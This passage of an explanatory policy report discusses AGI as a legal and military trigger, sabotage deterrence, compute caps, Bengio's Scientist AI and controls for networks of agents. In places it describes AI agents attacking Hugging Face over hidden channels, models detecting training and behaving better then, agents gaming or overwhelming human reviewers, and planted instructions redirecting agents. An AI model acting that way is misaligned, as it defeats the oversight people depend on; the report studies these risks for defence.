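The gap could also differ between dangers. Dangerous cyberattack capabilities seem to be arriving well before AGI as more strictly defined. The evidence that AI can guide a novice through laboratory work is much weaker, though it comes from 2025 models. Fully autonomous AI research would require much of the judgement that METR found lacking, so a system that could do it might be close to AGI.

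A hospital that needs two years to secure its network shouldn't wait for AGI before starting. If AI becomes able to hack at an expert level in 2027 and AGI arrives in 2050, a hospital that waits for AGI will be exposed for 25 years. If both happen in 2027, it will be exposed for two years.

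## What the answer changes for law and national defence

A law needs a trigger, a condition that brings it into force. If only AGI could cause a catastrophe, lawmakers could write rules that took effect when AGI arrived. If a specialised model or a network of limited agents could also cause one, rules triggered by AGI might never apply to the system that did the damage. Hospitals can start securing their networks today without waiting for such a trigger.

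### The rise and fall of an AGI clause

The best-known rule triggered by AGI was in a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft stood to lose its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to make this arrangement workable.

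OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle a dispute over money. In December 2024 a news site reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies would also share revenue until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025).

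The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced new terms that they said would bring more certainty. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

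The profit test was at least measurable, but it would have been useless for safety. A company could earn $100 billion from a harmless chatbot, while a model that designed pathogens might earn nothing. Willison quotes a February 2026 joint statement in which the companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. If that definition was still the profit test, the expert panel would have had to judge OpenAI's earning power, with billions of dollars depending on its verdict. Even with excellent lawyers, the two companies eventually preferred fixed dates. Legislators can't do the same, because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, but they can learn from how hard the original trigger was to use.

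### Other triggers in law and company policy

| Trigger | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | OpenAI–Microsoft contract, until April 2026 | Microsoft would have lost some rights to OpenAI's technology |
| Generality and training compute | EU AI Act | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Developer size | Illinois SB 315, California SB 53 | In California, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
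| Dangerous capability | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack | OpenAI restricts the model's development and release |

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single arithmetic steps). The model has to be broad but doesn't have to match human abilities, so officials don't need to decide whether it is AGI.

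Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of ability and gets worse with time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after two years a developer could achieve with about $1.1\times10^{24}$ operations what took $10^{25}$ at the start. The European Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but only after someone has noticed the model.

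Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both single out large developers. SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This spares start-ups costs they might not be able to afford, and large companies build most of the strongest models. But revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do. The company that made MegaSyn propose toxic molecules was small and used a 2015 Mac.

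OpenAI uses dangerous capability as a trigger in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The policy affected development of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level and, according to Reuters, paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get full cyber capabilities.

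At Astra's launch, by contrast, Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" restricted nothing.

The capability trigger has its own weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it to its own model and chose the restrictions, and it can change all three. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" are also open to dispute, though less so than "most economically valuable work", because testers can build a protected network and see whether the model gets in, as AISI did.

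### Three systems and four triggers

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a useful example of a specialised system because its developers published its training compute. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports a figure of $1.07\times10^{24}$ operations. Suppose that a model of this kind and size could design a dangerous new toxin.

The second system is an imaginary network of 100 agents from 100 small companies. Each agent runs on a different model trained with $10^{24}$ operations. None is dangerous alone, but together they can break into a power company. The third system is GPT-6 Astra.

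| Trigger | Protein model | Network of small agents | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless OpenAI makes a formal declaration |
| EU rule on generality and compute | Misses it | Misses it unless the Commission designates a member | Almost certainly catches it |
| Developer size | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Dangerous capability | Catches it only if someone tests it for toxin design | Catches it only if someone tests the whole group | Catches its cyber ability |

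The protein model ESM3 is a factor of nine below the EU compute threshold, but the rule would not cover a larger version either, because it applies only to general-purpose models. Compute thresholds can cover specialised systems if lawmakers set a separate one for each field. The rescinded White House order set a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. ESM3 used about ten times that many operations.

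The network is harder to regulate because the law considers each model separately, even though training all its members took $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Adding up the members' compute would be a bad solution. The law would then cover any marketplace in which 100 harmless programs exchanged messages, but miss a dangerous network of 300 copies of one small model, because the model was trained only once. Testing the whole group would work better, but a network that forms by itself has no owner whom a government could order to test it.

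The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be an easier case in one respect, because nearly all of them were copies of one model from one large company. They also expose a different gap, because the EU Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the attackers were copies of an internal research model.

The choice among the last three triggers makes little difference for Astra, but it matters for smaller systems, where the triggers work best together. A government could use compute, with lower thresholds for fields such as biology, to decide which models to test, then base restrictions on the results. That would still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, as well as the simple missile-warning program that could start a war because of what someone had connected it to. Only a rule about how people may use AI would cover that program.

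### Whether RAND's five problems need AGI

Much military planning also starts from AGI. Mitre (2025), who works at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI would create five problems for national security. His opening example was an AI company that could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. Such a system would transform cyberwarfare even if it could only program.

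His first problem is a "wonder weapon" that gives one country a sudden, decisive advantage. For example, it might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computers that a single cyberattack left the enemy unable to strike back in the same way. This would take extraordinary skill, but only in one field, and a state already has spies and military planners who could supply most of what a specialised hacking system lacked.

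Such a weapon may be very hard to build, whether or not AGI comes first. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI couldn't reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the whole attack, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and keep vital systems off any network. Even an attacker with a 95% chance of disabling each of 20 independent launch systems would have only a 36% chance of disabling all 20. The odds would be better if the systems shared a weakness, such as one communications network, so the defender has good reason to keep them separate.

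The second problem, a gradual shift in the balance of power, depends more on generality than the other four. Mitre notes that in military history the country that adopted a technology well has often gained more than the country that invented it. AI might favour those who search for hidden forces over those who hide them, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. A narrow program that analysed sensor data could cause the first shift. But a country whose AI could do most jobs would gain in its factories, laboratories, supply lines and headquarters at once.

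Mitre's third problem is an AI that acts as a "malicious mentor", guiding people without expertise through making a dangerous weapon. A mentor must know its subject broadly and be able to explain where a beginner went wrong, so MegaSyn couldn't act as one. A mentor needn't be AGI, though, because it doesn't have to be good at tax law or music. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, and the 2025 trial with novices supports his caution. Fearon considers the spread of such weapons, along with mass subversion, a greater threat than a war between great powers.

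The fourth problem is an AI that acts independently and resists attempts to stop it. Agents that few people would call AGI did a limited version of this in the attack on Hugging Face, though they lost their access within days. An AI that governments could not shut down for years would probably need much broader abilities, for the reasons Carlsmith and Bengio et al. give.

The fifth problem, instability, can arise even if AGI doesn't exist. Mitre warns that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. A country that wrongly thinks its rival will have AGI next month may act as if that were true.

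Progress on one national security problem can make another worse, as Mitre warns in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government might keep its best models secret so that amateurs couldn't misuse them. Its rivals would then know less about what it had and might assume the worst.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

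RAND has also tested how officials might respond to the fourth problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours. Between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

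In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

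The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | A forceful response to an act of war, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| Rogue AI | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

A government can't easily prepare to fight China and ask for its help in the same week. Players in all four runs wanted a better way to trace AI attacks and a private channel to China set up before the crisis began.

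They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the United States could carry out a targeted shutdown, because the government would need to know which machines were at risk and work with their manufacturers, some of them foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet links that officials would use to organise a response.

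Smith and colleagues list seven issues that the players' decisions depended on, including who had attacked, what might come next and what the AI's goals were. The list does not include whether the agents counted as AGI. An official deciding whether to cut off a water plant needs to know what the attacker can reach, which may be the same for a general system and a specialised one.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because the designers chose the plot. It is also limited evidence of what a real government would do, because current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. But a later incident makes the concern about tracing attacks look reasonable. After Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, OpenAI took another week to connect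 the attack to its own models. If the agents had hit a power company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have suspected the wrong country for that week, which is a long time in such a crisis.

Smith and colleagues know that experts disagree about what AGI is. They expect American policy to develop mainly in response to crises, since the possible effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to deal with them all in advance. They want plans ready for a crisis involving AGI "or merely advanced AI". Mitre gives similar advice about loss of control and about China unexpectedly getting ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience and uses the single term "advanced AI" for existing systems, AGI and superintelligence. That is sensible for this purpose, because resilience measures such as backup generators in hospitals work just as well whichever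 kind of AI caused the power cut.

### What practitioners and strategists conclude

People who work in national security seem to worry about both present dangers and AGI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median length of government service was ten years.

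When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to American security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% included automated disinformation, neither of which requires AGI. People gradually handing over decisions to AI was in the top three for 39%. Respondents most often named speed of response as a gap in American defences (59%), followed by laws and regulations (48%).

About 63% of respondents also expected something like AGI by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median respondent put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

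These figures don't represent the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and through recommendations, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the answers, though, because the survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before the company disclosed the attack.

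Respondents agreed most strongly on a rule that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. About 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, a US Senate committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a rule would apply to the simple missile-warning program as well as to AGI, though an officer might still approve whatever the program recommended.

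*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It concludes that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate the other. The country would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth or power. This agrees with Mitre's point about adoption and weakens the case for treating AGI's arrival as the decisive moment.

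CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It says the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't see it arrive. A general with a different plan for each phase might then not know which one to use. CNAS recommends tracking the resources going into AGI and setting performance thresholds for the best models. If those thresholds measured particular abilities, they could guide military decisions without anyone having to decide whether a model was AGI.

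CNAS makes more aggressive recommendations. It wants the US government to practise deciding when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. It also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will conflict, but thinks governments have to manage that tension because neither unlimited competition nor full cooperation is realistic.

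### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a more developed proposal for how states could stop one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. If one state made a reckless bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and quiet interference in training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and the power stations that supply them, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

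Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in something like this position, because data centres are large and hard to defend. They want states to make the arrangement safer by telling one another how they would respond to particular actions, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in an important respect, because under this proposal a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge how close the rival is. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see.

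Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to make a breakthrough that would let it dominate others. Spies detect 80% of real cases, but they also raise a false alarm in 20% of the other years. The chance that an alarm is real is:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}\approx 17\%$$

About five alarms in six would be false. But if a government thought domination would be ten times as bad as the consequences of a successful attack on the data centres, it would have a reason to attack whenever the chance of domination exceeded 10%. It could therefore rationally start a war over an alarm that was probably false. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2%, an alarm would be right about two times in three.

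A vague threshold makes false alarms hard to avoid. Intelligence analysts looking for AGI would first have to agree on what it was. Otherwise, one might report that China already had it while another said it was 20 years away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that they don't use AGI as the threshold. Their main concern is fully autonomous AI research, which is more definite but still difficult to measure. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only estimate the change in the pace of research there within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know far less.

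Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI makes the balance of power harder to judge. A government can count missiles and aircraft, but it can't count AI in the same way, and tests of what AI can do are imprecise. Two countries could therefore go to war because both expected to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that governments should try to prevent attacks on AI projects. He considers three ways to do this: making an attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and giving rivals reasons to prefer peace. He warns that threats of retaliation are weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish, yet the deterrence proposal starts with covert sabotage. A company whose training run failed might blame a foreign power when the cause was an ordinary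 software fault or damage done by its own AI agents.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would make countries safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might help by showing countries where they stand. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. His view has some support from 2026, when OpenAI missed warnings weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is hard to achieve in a race. Much of the best evidence in METR's report on Anthropic was redacted, so even a fairly open company may be willing to reveal little.

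Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control won't work well either. Civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, perhaps through special hardware or digital watermarks. This could prevent some misunderstandings between armies, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a civilian company's test.

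The threat of sabotage may still deter a government that can't be sure where its rival's limit lies, as sometimes happened during the Cold War. But the proposal is safest when the trigger is a visible act, such as building a giant data centre in breach of an agreement, and most dangerous when it is a hidden ability. AGI would be a particularly bad threshold, because a dispute over whether a country had crossed it could lead to an attack.

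### Why planners should keep AGI in view

Despite the objections to AGI as a trigger, it would be a mistake for governments to drop the idea altogether and prepare only for cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research, because rules written for known dangers can fail to cover a change across the whole of society.

If AI stayed below the danger thresholds for those three abilities but became good enough at everything else to replace most office workers within five years, no capability trigger would go off. Yet income tax receipts would fall, young people would struggle to find a first job, and governments might come to depend on a few companies for most of their administrative work. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and designing them would require looking beyond hacking and viruses.

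A list of known dangers can also be incomplete. If each new general model had a 5% chance of posing a serious danger that nobody had thought to test for, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the next 20 did. This is a good argument for keeping generality in the law, as the EU does, because the broader a model is, the less anyone can be sure that a short list of tests covers what it can do.

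Governments also have to think about AGI because their rivals do. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it isn't yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Even an American planner who considers the concept meaningless needs to know whether Chinese leaders believe in it and what they think Americans are about to build.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including ones with AGI or superintelligence. Such scenarios can be useful without an exact definition of either term. Officials can ask what they would do if AI took over most office work, just as they plan for a severe recession without knowing when it will happen or how deep it will be.

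They can then base triggers on the change itself. A finance ministry might decide now what it would do if income tax receipts fell by a tenth while the economy kept growing. It could check that figure every month, without needing a panel of experts to declare that AGI had arrived. Such a trigger goes off only after the change has begun. That may be acceptable for taxes, which a parliament can change within a year, but it would be far too late for a virus whose cases double with every round of infection.

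Political power is a harder case because workers and soldiers would have much less power to insist on legal protection once the country could replace them with AI. Rules about who controls an automated army, or who may switch off the systems that run a government, therefore have to be in place before then, even if nobody agrees on whether to call the technology AGI.

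## Safeguards researchers propose

A law can require a safeguard only if someone has invented one that works. Researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards, but most are designed around one view of where the danger lies. A cap on the size of training runs might prevent a company from building an AGI, but it wouldn't have affected MegaSyn, which designed toxic molecules on a 2015 Mac. Screening DNA orders might keep someone from obtaining a deadly virus, but it can't stop an AI agent from attacking a power station.

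Some AI companies already restrict who can use their models for hacking, and outsiders have tested some of those restrictions. The more ambitious plans, for controlling AGI or large networks of agents, are still mostly theoretical.

### Caps on computing power

Aguirre considers AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence the most dangerous, and he wants governments to prevent companies from building very powerful ones. In *Compute accounting technical details*, he gives the example of capping a model's training at $10^{27}$ operations and its running speed at $10^{20}$ operations a second. The training cap is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the speed cap to keep it from working too fast for people to control.

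A developer might try to evade the training cap by secretly building a huge model and using it to teach a small one. Aguirre would therefore count the huge model's training towards the small model's total, along with fine-tuning and data preparation. If several models contribute to one answer, he adds up the computing power behind all of them, so a network of small agents could in principle reach a cap together. To enforce this, a regulator would have to find out which agents had contributed.

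Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through hardware, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Any cluster of chips that could do $10^{18}$ operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. At that speed, a cluster would take about 116 days to do $10^{25}$ operations, the size at which American developers would have to register a training run, and about 32 years to reach the cap. The United States would start with a pause on larger runs, then negotiate with China and other countries to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

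The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved. To offset the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would have to cut the training cap 243-fold over five years, to about $4\times10^{24}$ operations. That is four times the amount used to train the protein model ESM3. The rule would at first apply to a few giant companies, but after five years it would also cover many university laboratories.

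The caps are only a proposal. The rescinded White House order came closest, but it required developers to register models above $10^{26}$ operations and didn't limit their size. The speed cap wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the roughly 700 agents used $10^{15}$ operations a second, about what one advanced AI chip can do, together they would have used less than 1% of the amount allowed.

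### Liability for systems with all three properties

Aguirre would also make developers and operators strictly liable for harm done by AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and they could claim the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

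A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used no more than a tenth of the computing power allowed by the caps. Except for the computing limit, an accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system meets the standard. This would give companies a financial reason to sell safer designs, such as a highly capable system that gives advice but can't act on it.

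However, a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion, so the threat of being sued reflects only one two-hundredth of the danger. Aguirre therefore wants regulation as well:

| Properties in which the system is strong | Before training | Before release |
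|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These rules would cover some dangerous specialised AI systems. A hacking agent, for example, would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, so its developer would have to register it and pass audits. But a tool for designing toxins would be strong only in intelligence, so a developer could train one without telling anybody.

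### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio wants to keep AI general and intelligent but give it no goals. He thinks an AI could understand goals without having any, just as someone who studies con artists can predict their behavior without deceiving anyone. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in February 2025. It would combine a model of the world, which produces theories to explain data, with a component that uses those theories to answer questions. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and companies could use it as a guardrail that checks what their AI agents are about to do.

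Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. They worry that today's models learn human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human writing, and then learn to please people because developers reward answers that evaluators like. Their design has three stages:

1. **Label the data.** Software records most human writing as claims, along with who made them and when. A blog post calling a vaccine dangerous becomes evidence that its author said so. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as established facts.
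2. **Train the Predictor.** This model estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the data. On hard questions, another component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor takes their probabilities into account.
3. **Check before release.** Separate code decides what to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that seems too likely to cause harm.

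Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose developers rewarded a system each time it predicted that a bank would fail and the bank then failed. The system could learn to predict the failure of healthy banks, because a public warning might cause customers to withdraw their money and the bank to fail. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no such reward. Bengio and Richardson's team call this property consequence invariance.

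The guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of saying nothing. If $p$ is the predicted chance of harm after an answer and $p_0$ the chance after silence, the system stays silent when:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

The designers choose the threshold $\alpha$. If an answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the left side would be about 1.12. With a threshold of 0.69, which allows the odds to double, the system would withhold the answer. But raising a risk from one in a million to three in a million gives almost the same value, 1.10. Because the rule depends on the relative increase in risk, designers would probably need different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

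The guardrail could also check actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose that, given the evidence, one theory has a 90% chance of being true and puts the risk of the patch breaking a hospital's computers at 0.1%, while another has a 10% chance of being true and puts the risk at 20%. The average risk is about 2%, which a hospital might accept. A more cautious guardrail would use the 20% figure because that theory might be true. An earlier paper, whose abstract appears on the website of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, derives limits on the risk by searching for cautious but plausible theories of this kind. It ends with problems that researchers would have to solve to build a practical guardrail.

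### What the latest results on Scientist AI prove

The main result of the 2026 paper is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, and nothing in its training would reward that coordination. For example, if a plot required 20 particular wrong answers, and the Predictor had an independent 10% chance of giving each one, the chance of it giving all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion.

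Mistakes can also coincide without coordination. If the data contain nothing about a new virus, the Predictor might give 20 reassuring answers about it. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the best conclusions that the available data support, and those conclusions may be wrong. Their analysis doesn't cover misuse or unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They specify what the labelling software must do but haven't yet written a finished algorithm for it. This is a serious gap because their argument depends on separating claims from facts across an enormous amount of text.

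The proof is a reason to build and test such a system, but it isn't experimental evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Theory partly supports his optimism, but competitors will also want to know whether a Predictor with no goals can be as useful as today's agents.

Cost is another obstacle. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

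LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on existing language models that supports one of the reasons for the project. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to recognise when it is being trained and behave better then than later. If someone can build it, a design that removes the incentive to deceive would be more reassuring than good behaviour in training.

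### Four layers of protection for groups of agents

A guardrail that checks one agent at a time can miss a danger that comes from many agents together. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and ten agents each take an action with a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. Tomašev and colleagues, who expect that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of limited agents, want to control the network as well as its members. They propose four layers:

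| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Give agents safe rules for dealing with one another | A fee for filling a shared database with duplicates |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for each agent | A reliable way to stop it |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that nobody predicted | A search for groups that suddenly gain new abilities |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Insurance that costs more for riskier agents |

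If each layer missed 20% of dangerous events and the layers failed independently, only 0.16% would get past all four, compared with 20% if every layer missed the same events. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the plan needs failures to be largely unrelated, which is hard to ensure if AI models do much of the checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper covering more than 350 models, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

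Suppose a shop sends an agent into such a market to analyse its sales. The agent would meet these controls:

1. **Identity.** The shop registers the agent under a cryptographic identifier that nobody can forge and that is linked to the shop's verified legal identity. Any agent that it creates must also be traceable to the shop.
2. **Gated access.** Because the shop registered it as a data analyst, the agent can read sales records but can't run code or browse the web freely. It has to send requests for other services through a monitored gateway.
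3. **Circuit breaker.** One day the agent reads a document containing hidden instructions from a criminal and starts sending 50 times as many requests as usual. The market automatically slows it down. If many agents do the same, the market can pause all non-essential activity.
4. **Human review.** Investigators use a record that nobody can secretly alter to trace the requests back to the document. They let normal activity resume once they understand the problem and have contained it.

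The market could also require a deposit before an agent took on risky work. If cheating would earn the agent's owner $10,000 and the market caught a quarter of cheats, the deposit would have to exceed $40,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Such a deposit might deter a dishonest business but would be much less likely to deter a terrorist or a government.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every connection that lets the agents do useful work could also let harm spread beyond the market. A market with no connections would be very safe but almost worthless, because the agents are valuable for what they can do in the outside world.

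Human reviewers also can't check every action. If 10,000 agents each propose one important action an hour and each review takes two minutes, the market needs 333 reviewers working at all times. If the agents worked ten times as fast, it would need 3,333. A capable group of agents might deliberately overwhelm the reviewers or manipulate them. If reviewers check only unusual activity, agents may learn to stay just below the limit that triggers a review. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping these limits secret and changing them, as financial auditors do.

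Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful developers could lose customers to careless ones. Certificates might help if buyers would pay more for a certified agent, but the risk of a complicated job is hard to estimate in advance.

The central registry and controls would also be a tempting target. A person or a patchwork AGI that took control of them could switch off the protections or use them against everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures they propose are not yet fully developed.

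The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a circuit breaker could be more useful than registration. Registration would have added little, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. A circuit breaker could have been very effective, because even one message between the agents was abnormal. They were supposed to have no contact. But the circuit breaker would have had to monitor the hidden channels they used, and someone would have had to act on the alarm.

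### Where the network's rules run out

Tomašev and colleagues' controls need someone with the authority to run the market. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned and published in August, show how that authority shrinks as agents cross organisational boundaries:

| Where the agents work | Who can enforce rules | What is difficult |
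|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | The organisation | Errors can spread from agent to agent |
| Among organisations with a shared agreement | Each organisation and whoever runs the shared system | The agents may have conflicting aims |
| On the open internet | Nobody has authority over all the agents | It may be impossible to tell who owns an agent |

A company that runs every agent can give each one a limited role, keep full records and shut the whole system down. It can also reduce mistakes by making agents exchange forms with fixed fields. In one of the framework's examples, an agent books a flight from the wrong airport because a free-text request didn't mention where the traveller was. If the request had been a form, the empty location field would have prompted the agent to ask.

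A shared agreement can extend some of these controls to several companies. For example, it can define what counts as an authorised payment and require joint tests. But a company can't inspect its partners' agents freely or reverse a transfer by itself.

Safeguards are hardest to apply on the open internet. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At about 88 agents per owner, one person could make a dishonest agent look popular by having dozens of their other agents recommend it. A separate assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents.

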